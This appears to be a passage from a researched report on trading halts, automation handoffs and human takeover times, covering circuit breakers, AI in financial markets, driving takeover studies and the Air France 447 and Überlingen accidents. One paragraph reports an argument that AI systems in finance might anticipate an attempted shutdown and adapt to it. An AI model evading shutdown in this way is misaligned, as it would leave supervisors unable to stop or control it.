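Each time, the index later fell below the level at which trading had stopped. That doesn't mean the halts failed, because their original aim, according to Kodres in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, was to keep prices from overshooting in a panic, without necessarily changing their direction. Kodres adds that a halt gives buyers and sellers time to reconsider their orders. It also gives the clearing house, which stands behind futures trades, time to check that its members can pay and to call on them for more money.

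The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. It mainly measured how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next. These movements were unusually large on the four days but shrank soon after trading resumed. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The report is inconsistent about how calm the market became. According to its analysis, volatility settled near the level of other days in that turbulent spring, but according to its conclusions, it settled near the much lower level of January.

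The timing of the halts is a bigger problem. Three of the four began within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most erratic, so volatility would probably have fallen over the next hour even without a halt. The exchanges were also evaluating their own rule.

The same weaknesses affect *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, by the World Federation of Exchanges. This industry group found that returns steadied and selling pressure eased after the halts. It also compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no significant difference between them. But trading stopped in both groups, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without a halt.

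*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes over time between groups and finds that halts had more mixed effects. They made prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading and, in particular, brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen furthest, which is roughly what supporters of a pause would hope for.

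### When a coming halt makes people sell

When traders see a halt coming, some may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares. If enough do, they push the index to the trigger and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a halt. During a halt, investors can't sell their shares, however bad the news. They are therefore less willing to hold shares when a halt is likely, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers.

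The prospect of a trading halt can push prices down, which makes the halt more likely. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a 7 per cent fall triggers a halt. Investors would pay 2 per cent less for shares if they were certain a halt would stop them from selling, and the discount would be proportionately smaller if a halt were only possible.

| Fall justified by the news | Chance of a halt | Extra fall | Actual fall |
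|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 0.1 points | 4.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.4 points | 5.4% |
| 6% | 50% | 1.0 point | 7.0% |

The last piece of bad news justified a fall of one percentage point but caused a fall of 1.6, so the market became more volatile as it approached the trigger. Trading then halted, although the news in total justified a fall of only 6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in records of S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment, which let them study many days without a halt. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article based on an interview with Chen, as the market approached a trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, broadly as the model predicted.

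In their model, Chen and colleagues found that a halt tends to make investors worse off overall if they trade mainly to share risk, but can make them better off if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

China introduced automatic halts to stock trading on 1 January 2016. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the first trigger at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so people could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule from the next morning.

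In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues analysed second-by-second futures prices from those four days and the ten trading days before them. As the index approached a trigger, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, especially downward ones. Further falls in general did not become more likely, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of offers to trade with them did not grow.

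Jian and colleagues also examined a period without circuit breakers in which the index moved far enough to have triggered one. The index's distance from the trigger level had no significant effect on jumps then. This is better evidence than a comparison of calm and turbulent days because it separates the effect of the rule from that of a falling market. The evidence still rests on two bad days, and something else about those days could have contributed.

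Much of the trouble probably came from the small gap between China's triggers. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, which gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as they could. The United States had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997, a fall of about 4.5 per cent stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the total fall reached about 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. The exchanges raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 per cent the following year. They lowered the triggers to 7, 13 and 20 per cent after the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which the Dow fell about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes without setting off a halt.

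*An experimental study of circuit breakers* found that participants in nine laboratory markets traded earlier when a rule could close the market. Prices strayed no further from the asset's true value than they did without a rule, so trading early does not always distort the price.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the findings are compatible because they cover different periods. Chen and colleagues and Jian and colleagues studied the lead-up to a halt, while the exchanges mostly studied what followed. A halt could easily make the few minutes before it worse and the hour after it better.

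The studies conflict over how traders behave as a halt approaches. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020, rather than rushing to sell. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined nine halts in six countries that month and found that price movements accelerated towards the limit, although trading volume fell in most cases. Low volume could mean that sellers were waiting, as the federation thinks, or that buyers had withdrawn, in which case a few sales would move the price a long way.

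The March 2020 halts also provide little evidence of how markets behave as a halt approaches. On 16 March, trading stopped one second after the market opened. Only the 18 March halt came during an ordinary trading session, after prices had been sliding for more than two hours.

The Working Group's argument against a magnet effect is also weak for another reason. The group notes that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7, and 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching 13. But a magnet effect only makes a halt more likely, so these two cases don't rule it out. The group also notes that prices kept falling after the halts, so 7 per cent was not a natural resting place. That is little evidence about whether fear of a halt had sped up the fall to 7 per cent.

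Chen and colleagues face the opposite difficulty. Volatility rises in most steep falls, with or without a circuit breaker. Until the first halt of the day, a market closer to the trigger has by definition also fallen further, so it is hard to tell whether the volatility comes from the approaching halt or from the fall itself. Falls before and after 3:25 p.m. can be compared, however, because after that time a fall of 6 per cent no longer brings the market close to a 15-minute halt.

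The evidence for a magnet effect is strongest where triggers are tight compared with normal price movements and the next trigger ends trading for the day. With the wider American triggers, neither the harm nor the benefit is well established. Chen recommends setting triggers further away in more volatile markets. By that standard, South Korea's rule may be too tight, given how often it stopped trading in 2026, though frequent halts alone don't prove that it made the falls worse.

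Chen would also rather halt a market when there are direct signs that trading has broken down than when prices fall, and saw no obvious signs of breakdown before the American halts of 2020. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, calculate that a trigger based on volatility would reduce the magnet effect. Traders would find such a trigger harder to follow, however. Winkelmann (2025) describes the choice as one between simple, transparent rules and letting prices reflect news without delay.

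### Markets that depend on AI

A trading halt makes sense only if the market can do without trading for a while. In *AI and financial stability*, a set of slides for a conference of bank supervisors, Danielsson (2025) argues that AI systems can't be switched off in the same way. Financial institutions may depend on them to function, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents. Systems at different institutions also react to one another, and some might anticipate an attempted shutdown and adapt to it.

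The slides contain no data for this. A kill switch suits a program that only trades, like the one that nearly bankrupted the broker Knight Capital in 2012, much better than one that manages a bank's cash, because the bank's payments fall due even when the program is off. The bank could keep a simpler system or a trained team in reserve, but a team that never does the work would lose its skill, as Bainbridge warned.

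Speed is a further problem. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model investors who must decide whether to stay in a market or run, meaning that they sell or withdraw their money. A crisis occurs if enough of them run. Let θ be the share of investors whose exit the system can withstand. Machines that run always get out in time, while people get out with probability *p*. If μ is the share of investors that are machines, a crisis occurs whenever θ is below

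θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

Here *c* is the cost of staying and *b* is the payoff from staying if there is no crisis. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6. Then θ* is 0.3 if all the investors are people, 0.4 if half are machines, and 0.5 if all are machines. A financial system that could withstand the exit of 35 per cent of its investors would therefore be safe with only people but in danger in the other two cases, even though the underlying economy is the same in all three.

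A halt that closed every market at once would remove trading programs' speed advantage, because nobody could trade. But a program that foresaw the halt could sell before it, a faster version of the magnet effect, or, if some markets stayed open, sell something similar there. CME's staff took a minute to stop futures trading in 2020, which would be ample time for such sales. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that halts have contained the volatility caused by today's high-speed trading programs, but expect halts to work less well against AI that can plan across several markets. They have not tested this on real systems.

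As an alternative, Danielsson and Uthemann propose in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025) that central banks promise help in advance. Their facilities would automatically lend cash or securities to banks, and perhaps to other large firms, when market indicators reached set levels. Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case, but if AI systems all rushed to withdraw funds at once, a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours, too little time for a committee to meet.

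The promise could work even if no one ever borrowed. If everyone running a trading system knows that the central bank will step in after prices fall by a certain amount, none of them can profit from a strategy that needs prices to fall further. The prospect of a loan also gives investors a reason to hold on as prices approach the trigger, whereas an approaching halt leads them to sell before they lose the ability to trade.

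However, a firm that expects to be rescued may take bigger risks, and one that would gain from the loans may try to push prices down to the trigger. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest agreeing beforehand on the collateral borrowers must provide and valuing it below its market price, to give the central bank some protection against losses.

The paper also describes a more ambitious version, in which a central bank's AI would ask private firms' AI systems how they would respond, then choose and carry out an intervention, either automatically or under a person's supervision. This fits poorly with the paper's warning that AI is least reliable in a financial crisis, because each crisis differs from those in its training data. That warning favours the simpler facility, whose limits people set in advance. The simpler facility is a pre-authorised action rather than a pause, since the central bank's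 system acts first and the market keeps running.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause is worthwhile if

harm while stopped + harm from the later decision < harm from the best decision available now

Pausing makes sense only if three conditions hold. The process must be able to stop, and stopping must do less harm than continuing. Someone must also be able to use the time to make a better decision than the one available now, because otherwise the pause only adds its own harm.

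A pause may help even if nobody uses it to think hard. During the flash crash of 2010, CME's system paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds at about 2:45 p.m., roughly when the market began to recover. Nobody could have studied the situation in five seconds, but new buy orders could arrive. One episode can't show that the pause caused the recovery, but it suggests that a very short pause can be useful when other machines supply what is missing, in this case buy orders.

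A driverless car can usually stop when it can't or shouldn't continue. Engineers use the term "minimal-risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. Stopping on the hard shoulder easily meets this definition and gives remote staff time to find out what is wrong. But a car stopped in a fast lane, or in front of a fire engine, may be more dangerous than one that keeps moving slowly. Whether a stop is safe therefore depends on the location as well as the vehicle, and the car has to keep making decisions until it reaches a safe place.

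Websites can stop partially, as the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others did in October 2026 after word leaked early of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. They temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported. This was a good case for a pause because a fix existed and engineers could use the time to install it. The disruption was also modest, since a reader can usually wait for an article. A hospital deciding whether to close its patient-record system for the same reason would have had to weigh delayed treatment against the risk of an attack.

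An electricity grid does not meet the first condition. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so when a grid stops, people lose power, as happened in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Operators can disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, but those customers lose power immediately.

An aircraft in flight can't stop either, so a person or a system has to fly it to a safe state. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, does this by choosing an airport, flying there, landing and stopping on the runway. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system turned on automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

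Its automated radio messages announced that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had been conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They could have taken back control but chose to leave the system on and monitor it. The operator cited cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure as reasons. It also pointed out that the system is all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not have taken over one task and left the rest to the system.

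## How quickly people can take over

Unlike the two pilots near Denver, someone who has been reading or answering messages isn't following events when a machine signals for help. Researchers have measured takeover times most thoroughly in cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself on certain roads and the person behind the wheel may do something else, but they have to take over when the car signals them to.

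### Takeover times in cars

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers. They usually define the driver's first deliberate action as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. They quote an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), which analysed 129 studies. Those studies reported 520 averages for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry.

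Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Four manufacturers testing automated cars on public roads recorded 1,143 takeovers, with averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the company. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. The companies reported these figures themselves, and their test drivers were watching the road as part of their job, so the times apply better to people supervising the car than to someone who has to take over while reading a magazine.

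Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which shows what slows people down.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
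| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of warning each rest on five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect. One study in the review by Liang and colleagues found that older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61, while another found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

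Studies disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover times were 10.8 per cent shorter with each step up in traffic, perhaps because busy roads keep drivers alert. It also links shorter takeover times to harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes, so a quick response may be a sign of danger.

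Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. A larger time budget added 1.35 seconds on average, which Zhang and colleagues explain by distinguishing how fast people can take over from how fast they want to. With time to spare, drivers check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. Takeover times measured under a generous deadline are therefore longer than people need in an emergency, and times measured under a tight one leave out checks that drivers would make if they had more time.

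### Acting before understanding

A driver can turn the wheel deliberately without knowing what is in the next lane. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) studied where drivers look during a takeover. Thirty Volvo employees travelled on a public road in Gothenburg in a car that appeared to drive itself. Someone in the back seat was actually driving it with hidden controls. When the car asked the participants to take over, they had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel.

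At the moment of the takeover request, 37 per cent of drivers' gaze was on the road. One second later it was 8 per cent, because the request had drawn their eyes to the instrument display. It returned to the level of ordinary driving, just over 70 per cent, about 15 seconds after the request. A driver who used all six seconds to take over would therefore have been in control for about nine seconds before looking at the road normally. Gaze in the first six seconds did not change significantly over four requests, so practice may do more to help drivers take the controls quickly than to help them look back at the road.

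Steering takes longer still to recover. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues analysed data from 37 drivers in a simulator whose automation switched off either every six minutes or when the driver had looked away for ten seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds after the switch, then made many, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* describes a similar sequence of no control, overshoot and stability.

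Drivers in the Merat experiment looked around erratically for up to 40 seconds if the automation had switched off because they weren't watching. Merat and colleagues conclude that people take over better when they expect to. However, the unexpected switches happened only to drivers who were already distracted, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of surprise from the effect of inattention.

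Some drivers need minutes to regain full control of the car after taking over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over. In another study it describes, unsafe behaviour did not become significantly less likely until 20 seconds after the takeover request. Researchers measure recovery in too many ways to give a single figure, but nearly all of their figures are several times the average takeover time.

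People may also be wrong about what they have just done. In the simulator experiment reported in *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, more than three-quarters of drivers, after taking over, accelerated and steered instead of braking. A third of those drivers later said they had braked. Half of all participants had not noticed the visual warning. Higher speeds also made takeovers worse. In *Quality of control takeover following disengagements in semi-automated vehicles*, Favaro, Seewald and colleagues found that the maximum drift from the lane more than doubled.

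The largest set of real takeovers comes from cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 of these takeovers. In about two-thirds of those with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

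In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the one in front when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou compared the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in the five seconds before that moment with the shortest in the five seconds after. It was shorter afterwards in 78.5 per cent of cases. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

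The drivers may still have responded well, because danger can increase for a moment after a correct response. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, so a collision is three seconds away. Braking that reduces the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second will prevent the crash with five metres to spare. But the time to collision falls at first, and would rise immediately only if the driver braked at more than 3.3 metres per second squared. Whoever sets the time budget has to allow for this brief increase in danger as well as for the driver's reaction.

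### Why an average makes a poor deadline

Most people respond fairly quickly and a few respond very slowly. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, has this shape. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted the averages from different studies better than an ordinary bell curve. The invented examples below have the same median and differ only in spread, measured by σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms.

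| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Mean | 2.8 s | 3.2 s |
| 95th percentile | 5.7 s | 7.9 s |
| 99th percentile | 8.0 s | 12.7 s |
| Share slower than 10 s | 0.3% | 2.4% |

In the first group, 40 per cent of people would miss a deadline equal to the mean, and one in a hundred would need more than eight seconds. The second group's mean is only 0.4 seconds longer, but about eight times as many people in it would miss a ten-second deadline. An experiment with 20 drivers could easily fail to distinguish the two groups.

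Zhang and colleagues warn that the slowest responses determine the risk of collision, and that their analysis cannot show how much time is safe. It also underestimates the average, because the studies left out drivers who never responded. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, two engineers at Southampton University, 26 people with no emergency to deal with took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. The researchers similarly advised designers to consider the whole range.

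The first example also gives more realistic values for the waiting rule's *r*, the chance per second that someone who hasn't yet responded will do so. This chance is about 0.01 after half a second, 0.64 after 2.5 seconds, and close to 0.7 from then until eight seconds.

If some drivers will never respond, a longer silence makes it more likely that a silent driver is one of them. Suppose 1 per cent are asleep or ill and the rest respond as in the first example. About half of those still silent after eight seconds will never respond, and after ten seconds the share rises to 78 per cent. The case for waiting therefore weakens quickly over those two seconds.

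### When a warning comes too early

Liang and colleagues argue in their review that giving people more time to take over helps only up to a point. Outcomes are poor when the time budget is shorter than the takeover time, improve as the budget grows, and decline gradually once it is longer than necessary. Drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm, or go back to what they were doing. In one experiment, drivers preferred a seven-second interval, and with nine seconds they paid more attention to their other task.

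The evidence for the decline is thin, and Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative relationship that researchers have not yet measured. They list nine example studies that compared several time budgets. Six recommended the longest budget they tested, so they could not have found one that was too long. Only one of the nine tested budgets over 15 seconds. It tested up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, but its criteria included efficiency as well as safety. In a further study, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

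*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) used a simulator experiment with 57 people to look for the best margin between taking over and reaching an obstacle. It reports that safety and comfort were best when drivers had five to six seconds left after taking over. But every request came seven seconds before the obstacle, so these drivers were the ones who had responded in one or two seconds. They may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled, and the result doesn't show that a slower driver would do as well with more time.

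The experiment gives better evidence against using one time budget everywhere. With the same seven-second budget, drivers in heavier traffic braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict the driver's takeover time and add a margin. Cameras and sensors can already detect whether a driver is looking at the road or holding the wheel, and a control room could similarly record whether an operator is at the desk or dealing with another alarm.

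Another option is to warn people twice, first to prepare and then to act, so that the early notice does not have to look like an emergency. This suits incidents that build up slowly, such as the Czech overload, better than sudden attacks.

### Cockpits, control rooms and security desks

Participants in takeover experiments know that a request is coming, and airline pilots in training usually know what is coming too. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested what happens when pilots don't know. In a simulator, 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies that they practise regularly. They responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came as they do in training, but less appropriately and with great variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Times from drills are therefore likely to underestimate how long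 people take in real incidents, especially the slowest people.

Control-room operators have a different task, because an alarm seldom tells them what to do. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test grid operators who receive advice from a machine. The method measures the time from when the problem appears to when the operator has put a plan into effect. It also scores how many changes the operator made and how far the grid remained outside its limits. This captures much more of the response than timing only the first input, but the method was tried with only one participant, so it gives no typical time for operators.

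People respond more slowly when several alarms go off at once. EEMUA 191, an alarm system guide widely used in the process industries, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one operator. A serious disturbance can set off dozens in a minute, and the operator then has to work out which ones matter before dealing with any.

Security teams often report how long they take to acknowledge an alert and to contain an attack. Acknowledging an alert can mean only clicking on it. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell security products. One such company, CrowdStrike, promotes a target of detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and containing it within 60. Its *2025 Global Threat Report* gives 48 minutes as the average time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to another, and 51 seconds as the fastest. A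 team could therefore meet the containment target and still fail to stop an average intruder from reaching a second computer.

The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* from IBM, which also sells security services, puts the average time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. For most of that time nobody has noticed the attack, so the figure is a poor measure of how fast an analyst can respond to an alarm. Neither company's figures measure how long a person needs to understand an attack.

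Driving studies are a better guide to what speeds up or slows down a takeover in these jobs than to how long it takes. In a control room too, sound is likely to work better than a silent display, and people who are busy with something else or have never practised a takeover are likely to be slower. The times themselves don't carry over, because a driver sees most of the danger through the windscreen and mainly has to choose between braking and steering, whereas an operator may have to compare readings from a dozen places and telephone a colleague before acting. For an operator who has to diagnose a fault, 2.72 seconds is closer to the time needed to notice the alarm than to the time needed to make a decision. An analyst who handles alerts all day may be quicker than a driver who hasn't taken over for a month, but only with familiar attacks.

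### Performance after automation fails

Bainbridge expected automation to leave people less able to take over. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) describes the main quantitative support for this, a 2014 analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues of 18 experiments. The more a task was automated, the better people did while the automation worked and the worse they did when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to choosing actions.

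People seem to take over more slowly when the automation is more capable. After adjusting for urgency, warnings and other tasks, Zhang and colleagues estimate a takeover time of 1.62 seconds with partial automation and 2.15 seconds with conditional or higher automation. But the danger may not rise steadily with the level of automation. Lu and colleagues cite researchers who consider the middle levels the most dangerous, because people must monitor automation that rarely requires them to act. More capable automation can still reduce overall harm, even if people handle each failure worse, because fewer failures reach them.

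Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged the finding in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find the expected trade-offs. Much of the earlier evidence came from simplified tasks, often with students. Trained crews with procedures, colleagues and many sources of information may cope better when one system fails.

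Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a reply, *Absence of DOA Effects but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). If extra automation makes no difference to routine work in an experiment, that experiment cannot show what people lose in return for automation's benefits. The trade-off is therefore well supported in simpler tasks and uncertain in control rooms, where people are better trained but failures are harder to diagnose.

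### Turning response times into rules

Because it is uncertain how quickly operators can respond, reactor safety analyses in many countries do not count on any operator action for the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. Automatic systems must keep the plant safe until then. Some countries have used shorter periods, such as 10 or 15 minutes, and many allow longer for work outside the control room.

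Operators can still act during those 30 minutes, but the plant's safety must not depend on it. They can therefore spend the time finding out what has happened instead of rushing. The period is deliberately far longer than it takes to press a button, which leaves time to correct a wrong first diagnosis. To allow this, designers must build automatic systems that can keep the plant safe for half an hour. A grid operator couldn't simply adopt the same rule, because Spain's automatic protection kept the grid together for only 22 seconds after the first large trip.

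UN Regulation 157, the international rule for cars that keep their lane and speed without supervision, requires the car to ask the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of what it can handle, and to keep driving in the meantime. The car must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request before beginning a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop. It may begin at once after a severe fault, and must respond to an imminent collision itself. The rule applied to speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour when it took effect in 2021, and later amendments raised the limit to 130.

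Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds to take over, as Liang and colleagues note. That would be enough for about 99.7 per cent of the drivers in the first invented example. But it is less than the 15 seconds that drivers in Gothenburg needed to look at the road normally again, and much less than the 35 to 40 seconds that steering took to settle in the Merat experiment. The regulation partly allows for this by requiring the car to confirm that a driver who takes the wheel after a request is also attentive, for example from their gaze, before it gives up control.

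## How handoffs have failed

Extra time doesn't guarantee a good handoff, though a driver who gets ten seconds to take over may need more. In four of the five failures described here, people had minutes rather than seconds. The handoffs went wrong in six ways, and one incident can involve several.

| Type of failure | What happens | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Late transfer | Someone gets the decision with too little time left to use it | Überlingen, 2002 |
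| Unexplained transfer | A person gets control without learning why | Air France 447, 2009 |
| Contested authority | Two parties give conflicting orders and no rule ranks them | Überlingen, 2002 |
| Hidden retaking | A machine takes control back without the person realising | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 |
| No one empowered to stop | A machine keeps acting and nobody has the means or a clear mandate to halt it | Knight Capital, 2012 |
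| Too many requests at once | Many machines ask the same few people for a decision | Waymo, 2025 |

### Air France 447: control without an explanation

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, and at 2:10:05, about eight minutes after the captain left, the autopilot disconnected.

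The copilot in the right-hand seat took over. An A330's computers normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Without reliable airspeeds, the computers switched to a mode that lacks this protection, so the pilots lost it just as they took control.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the airspeed readings. The crew therefore knew part of the reason for the disconnection, but neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. One read out warning messages in no clear order while the pilot flying raised the nose from about 2.5 to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began sounding continuously. The pilot flying added thrust and kept pulling the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

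Control then changed hands twice more, both times without the standard announcement. At 2:11:37 the copilot on the left took over, and the copilot on the right took control back almost immediately. The captain returned about five seconds later, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. Within moments, when the danger was greatest, the stall warning stopped because the airspeed readings it depended on had become invalid. About half a minute later the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, but the readings then became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

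The BEA's training records list a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed in the 2008–2009 season for each Air France 447 copilot, although AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that neither had training in flying by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeeds. They probably lacked such practice at cruising altitude. Surprise probably also made the task harder, as it did for the pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested.

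More human authority would not have helped, since the pilots already had full control. Software with the authority to hold the previous pitch and thrust for a minute might have kept the aircraft stable until the airspeed readings returned, though it would have been flying through turbulence without a reliable speed. The left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand and standby displays recovered about half a minute after it did. The procedure already gave the crew a clear rule, but they had to recognise that it applied. A message naming the fault and the procedure when the autopilot disconnected would have made that easier.

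The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, including some on pilot training, simulators, cockpit displays and how a captain hands over before resting. Air France changed its equipment and crew training.

### Überlingen: two orders at once

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching the same point over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend if two aircraft come too close. The pilots had to carry out its instructions themselves. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

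| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an order to descend | No order from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS instruction to climb | TCAS instruction to descend, which the crew follows |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order and the crew acknowledges it | |
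| 21:35:10 | | TCAS instruction to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instruction to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the controller should have given the order at least 90 seconds before the collision, about twice as early as it came. The controller was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. The main telephone line was also out of order, and the controller had been trying to reach another airport on the reserve line until two minutes before the accident.

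The Tupolev's crew noticed that the two orders conflicted. The copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either TCAS instruction until the Boeing's crew reported theirs, 13 seconds before the collision.

The BFU found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, notes that US rules already gave TCAS precedence over the controller, while the rules of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, didn't address which came first. In November 2003, ICAO gave TCAS instructions precedence everywhere, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

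A rule that put the controller first would have been just as clear but would not have prevented this collision. The controller had ordered only the Tupolev to descend, so the Boeing's crew would still have followed TCAS and descended too. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The BFU also rejected checking a TCAS instruction with the controller, because the conversation could use up the time left to avoid a collision.

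A second controller might have noticed the problem minutes earlier, when a routine change of altitude would have solved it. Giving the autopilot authority to fly the TCAS instruction itself could have helped at the end. The rule would have been much easier to introduce than either, and crews would have needed it anyway the next time a controller was late. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the control centre, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

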